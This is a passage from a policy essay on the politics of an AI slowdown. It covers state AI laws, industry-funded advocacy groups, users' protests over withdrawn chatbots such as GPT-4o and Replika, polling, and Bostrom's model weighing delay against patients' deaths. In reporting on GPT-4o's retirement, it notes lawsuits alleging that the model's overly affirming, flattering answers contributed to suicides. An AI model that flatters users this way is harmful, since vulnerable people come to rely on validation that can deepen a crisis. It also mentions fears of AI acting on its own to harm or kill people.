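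The final law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is much lighter than the earlier one, but it has no exemption for small firms, which were partly exempt before. It does make special provision for insurers, healthcare organisations and medical devices. California's rules on similar systems, which start on the same day, exempt companies with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

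The law will change very little for most small businesses. A bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot has no new duties, because the law doesn't cover marketing or tools that only draft and summarise. If the bakery uses software to rank job applicants, it must tell them. If the ranking contributes to a rejection, the bakery must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, let the applicant ask a person to reconsider. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

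One clause helps small firms directly by voiding contract terms that would make a customer pay for a developer's own unlawful discrimination. The protection doesn't cover customers who use a tool in ways the developer never intended. A ten-person firm that accepts a vendor's standard contract could hardly have negotiated this protection for itself.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and businesses have again asked for more time. In October, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that firms should have at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Technology and banking groups also complained about the short timetable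 (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Some of Crenshaw's objections, such as the difficulty of tracing personal data through complex vendor chains, apply much more to banks than to small businesses such as bakeries.

Throughout the dispute, business groups mostly sought delay and lighter duties for all businesses. This makes sense for a lobby with members of every size, because exempting small firms would leave its largest members to face the law without their most sympathetic allies.

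### Virginia, California and Europe

In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill that resembled Colorado's, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* quotes his objection that the bill was "especially onerous" for smaller firms and startups without large legal departments. It is hard to know how much this objection influenced his decision, since Youngkin was a Republican and a former investment executive who might have vetoed the bill anyway.

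California's Senate Bill 1047 came closer to the proposals for slowing frontier AI. It would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and from companies that spent over $10 million modifying such a model. Almost no small business would have had to comply, yet more than a hundred startups signed a letter opposing the bill, organised by the startup investor Y Combinator. Many startups build on models that large companies release for anyone to download. Their main worry was that these companies would stop releasing them if the law made developers answerable for what other people did with the models.

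Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The startups had wanted a veto, but this reasoning was almost the opposite of their complaint, and a law based on it would have covered many more of them. The veto did not commit the state to leaving small developers unregulated.

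The European Union's AI Act included relief for small firms from the start. Small firms can use simpler paperwork and get priority access to official testing schemes, and they face lower maximum fines. For the most serious violations, the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small firm it is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending several of these concessions to companies with up to about 750 employees.

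The delay the EU agreed in May 2026 helps companies of every size, and some of the strongest pressure for it came from large ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats the EU's decision as a sign of the same worry about overregulation that led Colorado to revise its law.

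### Who pays for the campaigns

By Olson's reasoning, a bakery has too little at stake in an AI law to pay for a lobbyist, but a technology company has enough at stake to campaign in the bakery's name. It can do this through an industry-funded group, which is an organisation that speaks for users, patients or small firms and is partly or wholly funded by companies with a stake in the outcome.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, set up "AI for America" in 2023 and gave it $25 million to promote AI's benefits. According to TechNet, the first video in the campaign's first series was about small businesses. The speaker was the chief data officer of Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses. The campaign had already run a television advertisement in Washington, D.C., and in parts of California, Colorado, Florida and New York. TechNet named itself as the sponsor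 when it announced the advertisement and the videos.

The American Edge Project, whose early funding came from Facebook (now Meta), ran advertisements in which small business owners warned Congress against new rules for technology companies. A shop owner who relies on Facebook advertisements may sincerely fear a law that would break up the company, but probably wouldn't have paid for television time to oppose it. The campaign mostly concerned competition law at first, but an AI campaign could easily use the same approach.

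The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has supported several campaigns, including the American Innovators Network, which it launched in April 2025 with Y Combinator and a few AI companies (Axios, 2025). The network aims to represent startups, or "Little Tech", and its launch statement names its partners. It opposed New York's RAISE Act, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), even though the bill set safety rules only for the largest AI developers. Governor Hochul signed a version of the bill in December 2025.

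The American Innovators Network also supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and promised in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation* to mobilise supporters in all 50 states. By then its partners included Scale AI, in which Meta agreed to buy a 49 percent stake that June, so "little" no longer described all its partners well.

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its offshoot Build American AI promotes federal rules in place of state ones. As a non-profit, the offshoot doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. In November 2025 it began a $10 million campaign that planned to generate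 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*. The year before, legislators had reacted badly to calls that TikTok arranged.

Other groups use disabled people's experiences in a similar way. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has sued many states over their internet laws. During the International Week of the Deaf, it published Foster (2026), in *The Transformative Power of AI*, on how AI gives deaf Americans new ways to connect. The topic is reasonable, since many deaf people use automatic captions. But NetChoice doesn't represent deaf people and doesn't have to mention what they dislike about the captions.

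Supporters of regulation advertise too. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million campaign called "Protect What's Human". Combs reports in *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI* that its endorsers include Megan Garcia, whose son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot. The institute got most of its wealth from one enormous gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Vitalik Buterin. Also in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

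Andreessen Horowitz accuses supporters of AI regulation of having hidden interests, a charge usually made against its opponents. The firm compares these supporters to the "baptists and bootleggers" who both wanted bans on alcohol sales, the first from conviction and the second because they sold it illegally. In the firm's version, idealists argue for safety while established companies pay for the campaign because rules keep out new rivals. Anthropic's gift fits that description about as well as Brockman's money fits the usual charge against opponents of regulation.

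Opponents of state regulation have announced several times as much money as its supporters, though the sums aren't strictly comparable because some pay for advertisements and others for elections.

### What happened to patient groups

Medicine has much more evidence on how company money affects advocacy groups. A 2017 study by Matthew McCoy and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* examined the 104 largest American patient groups, all with annual revenues of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on their board. Only 12 percent had published a policy for handling conflicts of interest that affected the whole organisation. The true figures for funding and board links may be higher, because many groups disclosed very little.

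The study didn't test whether the money changed what the groups said. A survey published the same year in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which included smaller groups, found that about two-thirds of the groups that answered its question on industry funding received some. About 8 percent of groups reported feeling pressure to change their positions to suit corporate donors. The true share could be higher, since few leaders would want to admit it. Staff may also avoid subjects they know would upset a donor, even if the donor applies no pressure.

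A dispute over opioids provides stronger evidence. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposed in 2015 that doctors should prescribe fewer opioid painkillers for chronic pain, 158 organisations commented. Most supported the guideline, but groups that took money from opioid makers were significantly more likely to oppose it than groups that took no industry money. The money may have changed their views, or the companies may have funded groups that already agreed with them. Either way, the companies amplified one side of the argument. Some patients had good reason to worry, because doctors later cut off people who had taken opioids for years, and the agency warned in 2019 against applying its guideline so rigidly.

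The Avastin dispute shows that groups without industry money can take a different position. Breast Cancer Action, which refuses money from drug companies, supported the FDA's decision to withdraw the drug's approval for breast cancer, while women taking it pleaded for the approval to stay. But refusing company money doesn't make a group more representative of patients. The women who defended Avastin were also patients, and they had more to lose from the decision.

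### Telling a front from a constituency

Industry funding alone doesn't prove that a group is a front, meaning that it pretends to speak for people while really speaking for a company. Critics often use the label for industry-funded groups, but funding shows that the sponsor expects to gain, and the people in the advertisements may still need what they say they need. The diet-food industry paid for newspaper advertisements in the saccharin fight, but diabetics did want a sweetener they could use.

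Several other facts are more informative.

| What to check | Suggests a front | Suggests a real constituency |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Listed members don't know they belong | Members chose to join, and many pay dues |
| Control | Sponsors or consultants choose the positions | Members vote on positions or elect the leaders |
| Disagreement | The group is silent when members and sponsors want different things | It sometimes asks for things its sponsors resist |
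| Money | One donor dominates, or the donors are secret | The group names its donors and could survive losing any of them |
| Timing | It appeared when the sponsor faced a new law | It held the same position before the money came |
| Outside evidence | Only the sponsor's surveys find the need | Government data or independent researchers find it too |

Google and Amazon have funded the Connected Commerce Council. In 2022, Politico contacted 70 of the small businesses in the council's directory, and 61 said they were not members. Many had never heard of it. The council's political demands may therefore come from its sponsors. Its 2026 survey could still be right, because the 4,000 people who answered may well find AI useful.

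The American Innovators Network is more open about its partners, and startups do worry about legal costs. But legislators go wrong if they assume that startups and shops want the same rules. A startup that sells hiring software wants its customers to carry as much of the legal risk as possible, while a bakery that buys the software wants the startup to carry it. The network can therefore represent its own members faithfully on a rule about developers' liability and still oppose the interests of most small businesses that use AI.

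Among patient groups, the Treatment Action Group passed the disagreement test in 1994, when it asked the FDA to demand larger trials from a company whose drug its members might need. The National Federation of the Blind does well on control because its members vote on resolutions, and on timing because it was working on cars for blind drivers long before it had ties to Waymo. A group doesn't have to disagree with its funders constantly, since a patient group and a drug company can honestly want the same approval. A single case of agreement is therefore weak evidence of industry influence, but a long record with no disagreement should make legislators more suspicious.

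The same checks apply to supporters of regulation. Megan Garcia sued the companies and testified to Congress before she took a prominent role in the "Protect What's Human" campaign, which suggests that the Future of Life Institute amplified a real grievance rather than creating it. But the grievance concerned chatbots and children, so it doesn't show that Garcia or other parents support the institute's campaign to ban superintelligence. Similarly, a shop owner who likes AI bookkeeping doesn't necessarily want Congress to override state laws.

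Industry money could matter a good deal in a fight over a frontier pause, because it pays to organise people who would otherwise not take part. The advertising campaigns and lists of supporters already exist. Sponsors could easily find small-business owners willing to say on television that AI keeps their business going, and many of them would be right. Viewers would have to work out for themselves that a frontier pause would let these owners keep using that software.

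## How AI users react to losing access, and what polls show

No government has yet imposed a frontier pause, so nobody knows how AI users would react to one. But since 2023, regulators and companies have several times withdrawn AI products that people were using, and researchers have studied what the users did next. These withdrawals are natural experiments, sudden changes that happened for reasons unrelated to the research. They are better evidence about deployment restrictions than about a pause, because the users lost something they already had.

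| Withdrawal | Who decided | What users lost | What they got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | The company, after action by an Italian regulator | Erotic role-play with an AI companion | The feature, for existing users only, the next month |
| Italy, April 2023 | The same regulator | ChatGPT | Everything, after four weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | One model within ChatGPT | The model, for paying users, within days |
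| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | The same model | Nothing so far |
| Chinese chatbots, summer 2026 | Several companies, as new national rules took effect | Companion characters that users had created | Nothing in the first few weeks |

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's collection of personal data to train the model. ChatGPT was four months old, but Italian programmers soon complained online that they had lost a tool they used every day.

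Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined whether Italy's ban had harmed programmers' work. They followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. To rule out causes common to all three countries, they compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in the other two over the same days. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then recovered.

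That figure refers to releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to install. On a typical day about 2.4 percent of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published one, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained just under a thousand such Italians, so about a dozen fewer people published a release each day. Their total activity on the site did not measurably fall, and the ban had no clear effect on users who listed no organisation.

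The two economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the first four working days of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer of the problems that others had reported. ChatGPT may have been giving less experienced users code with errors they couldn't recognise, although Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that it had simply distracted them.

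*Beyond Code* (2025) reaches a different result, finding that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7 percent in the first week. Even by that estimate, losing ChatGPT in 2023 was only an inconvenience for most programmers. A similar ban would probably do much more harm today, because models write far better code and programmers rely on them for more of their work.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day and subsided over the next three. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose about 9 percent. Copilot, an AI coding assistant from GitHub and OpenAI, remained legal throughout.

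The authority let ChatGPT return in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its privacy concerns. The complaints had some support in government, where Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had called the ban disproportionate. But the regulator and the company settled the matter between themselves before a mass campaign had time to form. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening service by leaving it ("exit") or complaining about it ("voice"). Italians had an easy exit, which gave them less reason to complain. If another country banned a chatbot on its own, its users would have much the same exit, which would weaken both the ban and the protest against it.

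### Grief over Replika

Replika is an app that offers each user an AI companion, which many users had come to treat as a romantic partner. In February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Companions Disappear* that the removal followed an enforcement action by the Italian data protection authority, which blocked ChatGPT two months later. Users far outside Italy also lost the feature.

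*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit before and after the update. Afterwards they used more language associated with grieving a death and more terms related to mental health problems. They also wrote more about refunds and expressed anger and disgust at the company. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the update caused these changes, and people who post on a forum about their companion are probably more attached than most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a separate study by other researchers with similar findings, in which users treated the update as their companion's death even though the app still worked.

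In late March the company restored erotic role-play for people who had joined before February. Users' anger had therefore changed its decision in under two months, without any help from a legislature. They seem to have directed that anger mainly at the company, though Italy's privacy regulator had acted first. American users could cancel their subscriptions, but they couldn't vote against Italian officials.

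### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented protest by AI users was over the loss of one model, GPT-4o. It had been the default in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the option to switch back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints filling ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, followed by a series of apologies. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

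Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it, mostly for work. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Losing a choice seems to have upset people separately from losing the product itself. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to talk about users' rights (28 against 15 percent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", half talked about rights. These numbers are small, and all the posts came from just 381 accounts. If the pattern is real, a government that bans a product should expect some anger from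 people who would hardly have missed it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o again on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked in August, reached a higher peak around the February retirement, and then gradually declined. The February protest failed even though it drew more posts than the successful one in August. The comparison isn't exact, because many people who complained in August would not yet have known the hashtag.

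OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for going ahead with retiring GPT-4o. It had made its newer models warmer and better at creative work in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the demand, since most ChatGPT users don't pay and couldn't have chosen the model. But a company that has improved the substitute and given notice is in a much stronger position than one that removes a product overnight.

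By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight, which allege that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. That trait was close to the warmth that the protesters wanted back. The OECD's summary, which an AI system wrote, presents the lawsuits as a reason for the model's retirement. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them, but they did make the model more costly to keep.

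Wu also sorted the posts by what people asked for. In 46 percent of the posts with an explicit demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they asked for access to GPT-4o. In 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, the reason was that nothing else was equivalent. Only 2 percent of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about switching to something else.

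These percentages are provisional. Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far checked only how it classified people's reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. Wu may also have been close to the campaign. In May, three months before Wu's paper appeared, #Keep4o Community's appeal to OpenAI, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), cited exactly the same number of posts.

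In March 2026 the campaigners published #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide*, with template emails that invoke European rules on digital services. In May they asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it as an extra, citing an accessibility survey of 645 people prepared for American state attorneys general. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, they also made a written submission to a United Nations meeting on AI governance. No legislature appears to have taken up their cause.

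In October, the Chinese technology site 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still campaigning to save GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI retired it. One long-standing supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could run it without OpenAI. Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from its service for software developers.

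The campaign has been persistent but small. Wu's 6,270 accounts came from all over the world, but far more people signed the kratom petition. Writing a post takes more effort than signing a petition, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, a few thousand people are not many for a product that was once the default in the world's best-known chatbot.

OpenAI now faces a similar dispute over ChatGPT's voice modes. On November 10, 2026, it announced that it would retire Standard Voice and Advanced Voice on December 11. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) calls for OpenAI to keep Standard Voice alongside the replacement, partly because some customers depend on it for accessibility. This campaign could be stronger than the one for GPT-4o if disability organisations adopt it, since they already know how to press a company or a regulator.

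### Companions in China

Users in China lost AI companions around July 15, 2026, when a national regulation took effect. Five government agencies had issued the rules on April 10 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The rules forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the characters that people had created in their general chatbots, while several specialised companion apps continued with new limits.

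Yuan and colleagues studied 89 discussions of the shutdowns, with about 3,400 comments and replies, on the Chinese social network RedNote. Many users saved their chat histories and tried to rebuild their companions on other services, though the rebuilt companion often felt like a different person. Volunteers helped strangers with the technical work. Users also complained to the companies, organised boycotts and appealed to regulators, consumer agencies and courts. The study gives no sign that any of this changed a decision, but it wasn't designed to measure that, and it ended on August 10, less than four weeks after the rules took effect.

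Some users blamed the government, while others suspected the companies of using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service or push people towards paid products, since rival apps were still running. Some users of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, wanted to punish the company by leaving bad reviews for its companion app, Maoxiang, but Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their own companions.

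Users here lacked a clear culprit, one of the seven conditions that should help a constituency to organise. The rules didn't specify how companies should shut anything down, so officials and companies could each blame the other. A broad rule that leaves the details to companies may therefore meet less organised resistance than a ban on a named product such as kratom. But China also gives its citizens fewer ways to pressure the government, and the record of what they said is incomplete, because 31 of the 120 discussions selected for the study had disappeared before collection.

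Of these cases, the temporary loss of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 may be the most similar to a government ban on an AI system that people need for their work, though it is not a close match. The loss lasted longer than the period economists studied in Italy and involved a far more capable model.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said AI was developing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, carried out the survey, which Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

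CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about their jobs, and most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Neither result shows support for a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want Amodei's short wait, the Sanders and Casar ban, better retraining for workers, or just fewer changes to the software at the office. The question about pace also leaves out the drawbacks of a slowdown, so a respondent can answer "too fast" without considering whether they would wait longer for a cancer drug or give up a tool they use.

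Labow divides the answers by party, but not by how often people use AI or whether they are disabled, seriously ill or own a business, so the results don't show whether people with more to lose answer differently. An ordinary poll reaches too few members of such groups to measure their views precisely. The AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points for its full sample. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, it would be about 9 points for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample and about 19 for 50 blind respondents. A poll could therefore put blind people's support for a slowdown at 64 percent when the true figure was anywhere from 45 to 83.

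### Why people who use AI may want it to slow down

Even without a breakdown, many AI users must be among the 64 percent who say AI is developing "too fast". Suppose that 60 percent of adults use AI at least occasionally (an invented figure). Even if all of the other 40 percent say "too fast", at least 24 percent of adults must be AI users who say the same, which is two-fifths of all users.

Their position is consistent, because a frontier pause would not affect the tools they already use. Someone who finds today's chatbot good enough for letters and recipes loses little by waiting for the next one, and may welcome the time to get used to the current one.

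The GPT-4o protesters, an extreme example, resented a new model replacing one they liked. If a pause had stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, most of them would have kept GPT-4o for longer. Some of the most attached AI users could therefore be indifferent to a frontier pause or even welcome it, though they would fiercely oppose a rule that took away their existing model. They might well tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

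People can also use AI because others do. An accountant may rely on it to keep up with colleagues who use it, while wishing that the whole profession would slow down. A law that applied to everyone would let the accountant give it up without falling behind, so their heavy use is very weak evidence of how they would vote on a slowdown.

Users may also value AI in one part of life and fear it in another. CBS News found that people were hopeful about AI's effect on science but worried about its effect on jobs. Silverman and colleagues, who surveyed disabled users, likewise wanted both better AI and firmer rules on its use. Either side can mobilise people with such mixed views, depending on which part of life a proposal seems to affect.

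### How a majority can lose

In April 2013, polls found that around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on more gun sales. A bill to require them got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. Many of the bill's supporters cared more about other issues, while opponents of gun control were known to vote on that issue alone.

The same could happen to a slowdown. In a district of 100,000 voters with the same views as the AP-NORC respondents, 64,000 would think AI is moving too fast and 8,000 would think it is moving too slowly. If the issue decided the votes of, hypothetically, 1 percent of the larger group and 10 percent of the smaller one, a legislator who supported a slowdown would gain 640 votes and lose 800. Supporting a slowdown loses votes overall whenever members of the smaller group are more than eight times as likely as members of the larger group to vote on the issue.

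Voters in the poll also did not clearly favor either party on AI. Thirty-nine percent trusted neither to handle it well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with it. Legislators who ignore the majority on AI can therefore hope that few of those voters will switch parties over it. But this also leaves room for either party to take up the issue, which would make a slowdown much harder to defeat.

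Some of the 8 percent who say AI is moving "too slow" may be enthusiasts who would be mildly disappointed by a pause and then forget about it. The people who would fight restrictions hardest could easily hold the majority view on AI's overall pace. A patient might think AI as a whole is moving too fast and still travel to Washington to defend one diagnostic tool.

Supporters of a slowdown also include a minority who feel strongly about it, such as people who believe AI may kill everyone and workers who expect to lose their jobs to it. Organised voters were mostly on one side of the debate over gun sales, but they could be on both sides over AI, which would make the large majority in the polls matter more.

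A survey experiment could test some of this by describing the same slowdown differently to randomly assigned groups. One group would read only that the government was considering a pause. A second would also read that existing products would stay available, a third that the pause might delay new medical treatments, and a fourth that it would remove a tool they had said they used. Differences in support between the groups would show how much the 64 percent figure depends on respondents not being told about drawbacks. For balance, other groups should read about the risks the pause was meant to reduce.

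The most useful follow-up question would be about action. Researchers could ask respondents whether they would change their vote over the issue, or offer to connect them to their representative's office and count how many accept. Ordinary samples include so few blind people, cancer patients or small-business owners that the researchers would need to recruit several hundred from each group. They could then see whether these people differ from other Americans in what they think of a slowdown or in how much they would do about it.

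## The argument that slowing AI costs patients' lives

Opponents of a slowdown have made people who might die waiting for a treatment central to their case. Their argument runs:

1. People are dying of conditions that AI could help to prevent or treat.
2. Slowing AI would delay that help.
3. So slowing AI would cost lives.

Supporters of rapid AI development call the deaths they attribute to slower progress the "invisible graveyard". Tristan Harris, a technology industry critic whose mother died of cancer, explains the argument's force in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*: if AI can cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die.

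The argument works only if the AI that would save patients is the same AI that a slowdown would restrict. Hospitals already use software that spots strokes on brain scans, but most proposals for a slowdown concern general-purpose models that nobody has built yet.

Newton (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this argument in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, published on November 18 in the trade magazine *Medical Economics*. Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records from the places that have treated them, and so has a commercial interest in how freely hospitals can adopt software. Newton complains that neither the executives who called for a slowdown nor the president who called their warnings a hoax asked what would happen to patients in the meantime.

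Newton starts from a Johns Hopkins estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this "the baseline a slowdown would protect". But that figure covers all diagnostic errors, and nobody has shown that AI would prevent most of them. The harm from a slowdown would be only the errors that better AI would have prevented during the delay.

### Two studies of tools already in use

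Newton's best evidence comes from two large studies. One concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Software at five hospitals monitored the vital signs and laboratory results of 590,736 patients and alerted staff to possible cases. Newton reports that sepsis deaths were 18.7 percent lower among flagged patients when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

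That figure comes from a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study by Adams, Henry and colleagues of 6,877 patients with sepsis, all of whom the software had flagged. The study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Their death rates differed by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill they were. The study didn't compare hospitals with and without the software, so the difference measures the benefit of responding quickly to an alert, and some of it may reflect other factors, such as how busy the ward was. The software may well save lives, but this study can't establish how many.

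The mammography evidence is stronger because it comes from a randomised trial. Researchers in Sweden assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI support or to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers, with no increase in false alarms, and had 44 percent fewer scans to read. But like the CD4 counts in the AIDS trials, the number of tumours found is only a surrogate for living longer, and some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 found slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women), a difference that could be due to chance.

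Both studies concern specialised tools that a frontier pause would leave in place. The sepsis study appeared several months before ChatGPT, and the Swedish trial began in 2021. Hospitals could still use and buy such tools, and their makers could still improve them. Newton points out that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI and that none of them resembles the runaway systems in the headlines, which is a good reason to think a frontier pause wouldn't affect them.

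Newton partly anticipates this reply and challenges anyone who wants to slow only frontier models to say so and write an exemption for medicine. Amodei's outline, at least, covers only frontier models.

The two studies would be much better evidence against a deployment restriction. If a law made hospitals switch off their mammography software, radiologists would immediately have more scans to read and would probably find fewer cancers. A broadly worded law could do this by accident, so Newton has reason to ask for precise wording.

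Newton also argues that "a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial", meaning that the danger from AI is speculative while its benefits are proven. The comparison is fair for mammography software. But no trial has tested whether stronger general-purpose models would save patients, so both sides of the debate over pausing frontier AI rely on forecasts.

### Cures that do not exist yet

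Even if all this is true, a stronger version of the argument rests on what future AI could do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, makes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligent AI that shared human goals would cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will.

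The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would live another 1,400 years or so. Launching now, with a probability x that AI kills everyone at once, increases life expectancy if

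(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. More generally, it increases life expectancy, adjusted for quality, if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 more years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

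Few people who want a slowdown propose never building superintelligence, so the more relevant question is how long to wait. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, waiting one more year improves a person's chances if

(1 − d) × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

where d is the person's chance of dying that year from ordinary causes, r₀ is the risk that AI kills everyone if launched now, and r₁ is the same risk after another year of safety work. This ignores the value of the year itself, which is tiny beside 1,400. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that r₀ is 20 percent.

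| Person | Chance of dying this year | Fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 percentage points |
| Average person, at the world's current death rate | 0.8% | 0.6 points |
| Average person, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2.1 points |
| Frail older person | 10% | 8.9 points |
| Terminally ill patient | 50% | No fall would be enough |

Bostrom also concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst-off, as many ethicists think they should, the best date for its arrival is even earlier. Bostrom adds that people's real preferences may differ, since an old person may want a slower pace for a grandchild's sake.

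The two rows for an average person differ because Bostrom treats 40 remaining years of life as a constant 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) risk of death every year. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people who can expect to live another 40 years are unlikely to die soon. The model therefore seems to overstate the harm of a short delay about threefold, though the error would shrink over several decades as people aged.

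Even so, in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Safety researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could then study the system itself. This reasoning counts against a long halt today but is fairly favorable to short pauses once a powerful new model exists.

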